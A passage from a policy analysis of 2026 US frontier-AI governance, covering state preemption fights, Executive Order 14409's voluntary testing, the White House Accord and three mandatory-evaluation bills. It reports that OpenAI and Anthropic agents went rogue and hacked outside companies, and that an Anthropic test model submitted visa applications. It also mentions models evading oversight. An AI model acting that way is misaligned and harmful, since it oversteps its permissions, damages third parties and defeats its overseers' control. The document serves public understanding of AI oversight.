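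Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious attempt at compromise on 4 June, when they published a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models.

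The draft included a federal standard, which earlier attempts had lacked. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and the danger that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. It also said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

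Safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that the bill would turn the states' minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan and other members have since proposed alternatives that would preserve stronger state laws.

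### One national rule, or none

One argument for overriding state AI laws is the cost of complying with many different ones. Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* noted, and a company that sells one model nationwide cannot easily build a separate version for each state. Trump's order stresses the burden on start-ups in particular. That worry is reasonable for AI laws in general, but the main duties in the frontier laws fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states have also converged on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called a common template, so a company that complies in California has done most of the work needed to comply in the other two. The laws could still diverge, as the audit requirement in Illinois shows.

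Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument when they object that a few states are setting rules for the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states' share of the US AI market at about 40%. The laws' backers openly hoped to create a national standard, on which voters in a state such as Texas would have no say. The objection is weaker as a constitutional argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, and it rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate in other states.

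Industry groups also object to state AI laws on national security grounds. NetChoice, a trade association, claimed that Colorado's law was creating a "fractured regulatory morass" that undermined the country's security and global standing. This is partly the argument about the race with China. A stronger argument is that state auditors lack the classified knowledge needed for some weapons-related tests of AI models. But that is a reason for federal testing, and it does not support removing state rules while federal testing remains optional.

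Opponents of preemption have often accepted that a national rule would be better in principle, but they object to losing state laws before one exists. Many Republicans share this objection. The governors who wrote to Congress in 2025 wanted to keep protections their states had already passed, and they had little reason to trust that Congress would replace them. The Center for American Progress suggested following the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal minimum and lets states keep stronger protections. That would satisfy those who fear a gap in protection, but companies would still face rules that vary somewhat between states.

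The opponents have the better case on frontier models. Complying with three similar laws costs little for companies of this size, and the laws are the only source of enforceable safety duties. A federal statute with the same duties would remove most of the objection, so the Obernolte-Trahan draft was more defensible than the moratorium.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Preemption without such a standard now has very little chance in Congress. A federal testing mandate would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

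Meanwhile, the states are doing more. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January. In mid-November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accused the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

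California may also go beyond disclosure. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that California had passed a law to certify independent organizations that verify companies' safety claims. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures, which Mills expected to include requirements for outside safety evaluators. If California adopts such requirements, frontier developers could be legally required to accept outside evaluation there, while CAISI's tests remain optional nationwide.

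## How the voluntary policy was tested in 2026

### Claude Mythos and the order Trump declined to sign

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to it through a program called Project Glasswing. A small group of companies that run critical infrastructure used the model to search for flaws in common software. AI models were now finding some flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The models could also turn some flaws into working attacks much faster than people could, which left defenders less time to repair their systems.

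The announcement changed the debate in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a "remarkable shift" among prominent officials, who in his view had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. "Dismissing" is a little harsh, since the Action Plan had asked CAISI in July 2025 to test for such risks. But testing had been a small part of a policy that was mainly about growth, and after Mythos it became a matter for the president.

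News outlets reported in May that the White House was weighing mandatory review of new models. A milder draft order reached Trump later that month, but he declined to sign it because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the two texts: the draft would have given the government early access to models for 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30. The draft Trump rejected was therefore also voluntary, and no mandatory scheme seems to have reached him.

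### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

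The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would not qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

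The government's 30 days of access end at the planned release to selected partners, which may come well before the public release. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows why this gap matters. A developer that shares a model with selected companies for months could change it after the government's access ends and before the public launch. It is also unclear from the order when the period would begin for a company that releases a model directly to the public.

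Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban. Congress could still enact such a requirement, and a later president could look for authority in another statute, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act. The clause also does not mention mandatory testing without a power to block release, although the word "voluntary" in the rest of the section suggests that the section does not authorize that either. A developer could not easily enforce the clause, because under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

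Secrecy makes that gap more serious. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow the scope of review without public notice. Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn what the government fears most. But the government could publish the procedure, including how long a decision takes, who can challenge it and what designation means for a developer, without revealing the questions.

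Trump's order does not mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as a body to consult. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation", but CAISI had announced three testing agreements four weeks earlier. The order added a role for the NSA and a fixed limit on access.

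According to CBS News, officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check what developers had to provide, how their trade secrets were protected, or whether the framework stayed within the order's limits.

### The breaches of the summer

The order was designed mainly to address people who use AI to hack. Section 4, for instance, directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting them. In the incidents that followed, however, AI agents broke into other companies' systems on their own.

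In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, members of the House proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had gone rogue and hacked outside companies (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The New York Times then reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

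These incidents showed that testing a model in the last 30 days before release, whether voluntary or mandatory, comes too late if the model has already escaped its developer's control during training or internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits of models and their development.

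### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded with another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which used the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or gaining access to other systems in unintended ways. The pact is not enforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

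The Accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, in a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each signer is to do the following:

| Deadline | Steps |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models |
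| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since the public can see in January whether a company has an auditor. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the audit. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor's work has no deadline.

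The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it in early October, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

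The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and his three vice chairs warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". One of the vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Biden also wanted early warning of dangerous models, but he made reporting a legal duty. Clayton's group has not said what it would do to a company that reports late.

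### The testing center moves closer to the White House

In April the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

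The center also published less after it was reportedly ordered in June to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on certain AI systems had stopped appearing. The Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which was accurate for American models, but the center released assessments of Chinese models until mid-September.

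In autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

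Critics fear that the White House could soften or hide the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the center more influence and money, and the hope for more money is reasonable for a body this small. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered a result. But the results on American models are secret and the staff answer to political appointees, so outsiders would probably not find out if someone did.

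### Three bills with mandatory evaluations

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious alternatives. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

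The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent verification organizations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards. Six House members, three from each party, introduced the original version in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill from his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan.

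Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent organizations, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, a requirement known in this debate as preclearance.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, because models can cause harm while still in the laboratory. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at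 once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a "very, very long wait", and the events of 2026 support them, since even in December 2026 only about 18 months had passed since Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute.

All three bills would let the government stop releases. None proposes mandatory testing without a veto, which would address many complaints about voluntary testing while giving officials much less power over companies.

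### One model under three systems

Suppose an American company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in web browsers and write working attacks that exploit them. It plans to give the model to a few security firms on 1 March 2027 and to the public in May.

Under an agreement with CAISSI, the company would normally offer the center early access to its model, perhaps to a version without safeguards. Testers would measure the model's abilities and report any weaknesses. The company could ignore their advice and release the model on schedule. It could also withhold the model from CAISSI or end the agreement without legal penalty. CAISSI would then have to wait until the public release and test the model as any customer could.

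Under Order 14409, the company could ask whether its model meets the classified threshold. If the NSA director designated it a covered frontier model, the company could give the government access from 30 January, 30 days before the security firms get the model, and consult officials about which firms to include. The designation by itself would not oblige the company to do anything, so it could refuse access and still give the model to the firms on 1 March and to the public in May. But its managers might hesitate to annoy an administration that buys AI services and can open investigations.

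Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need an evaluation by an independent organization and the government's approval before releasing the model in May. If it refused to take part, which it could do without penalty under the two voluntary systems, it could not lawfully release the model. Even if it cooperated fully, the government could judge the model too dangerous and block its release.

### The case for voluntary testing

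The best evidence for the administration's policy is the number of companies taking part. By May, five had announced agreements with CAISI, and Meta was the notable exception among the major American developers. Meta signed the Accord in September, but the pact's published commitments concern auditors and internal controls and do not require Meta to give the center a model. An agreement with the center also does not guarantee access to every important model, so the number of signatures overstates the policy's success.

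Voluntary arrangements are quick to change. Trump signed Order 14409 within about two months of the Mythos announcement, without needing a vote in Congress. Biden's Commerce Department spent a year on its reporting rule and did not finish it. The drawback is that officials can undo an informal arrangement just as quickly. In 2026 the center went through two directors, a new name and an informal change in its chain of command.

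A third argument against requiring approval for every release is that a president could hold up the models of companies he disliked and wave through those of his friends. Such favoritism is easy to imagine in this industry. Basu described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman", while OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political group aligned with Trump in 2025. Neither fact shows that politics has affected how any model was treated, but an official with the power to refuse approval would face that suspicion whenever he used it. This is a strong objection to preclearance but a much weaker one to compulsory tests that don't let the government block a release.

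David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, took the Accord as proof that the approach works. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The companies' promises were new, but they made them after their agents had hacked other businesses, and they had not yet carried them out when Sacks wrote this.

### The case against it

The most obvious objection to the voluntary policy is that it carries no penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote in their September letter that voluntary promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that the law should require independent monitors for all companies. Under a voluntary policy, a careful company may have to compete with one that saves time and money by refusing tests,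 an advantage that a law would remove.

Developers' positions on regulation are divided, or at least ambiguous, and a company's general support for it is a poor guide to the rules the company would accept. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the testing center. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the companies would build "robust internal controls". In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

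The administration's critics are also right that voluntary testing does not keep politics out. Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. Congress could pass a statute with a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a clear route to a judge, but a request comes with none of these. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. This is legally wrong, because clause 3(c) disclaims licensing authority, but it may be closer to the truth about how companies experience the pressure. The secrecy of the process makes it hard to tell.

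The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that a mandatory test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. With CAISI's present budget, mandatory testing could lead to long delays or become a formality. The institute suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since only about five companies are at the frontier. To rely on government testers, Congress would need to pay for more of them before making their tests mandatory.
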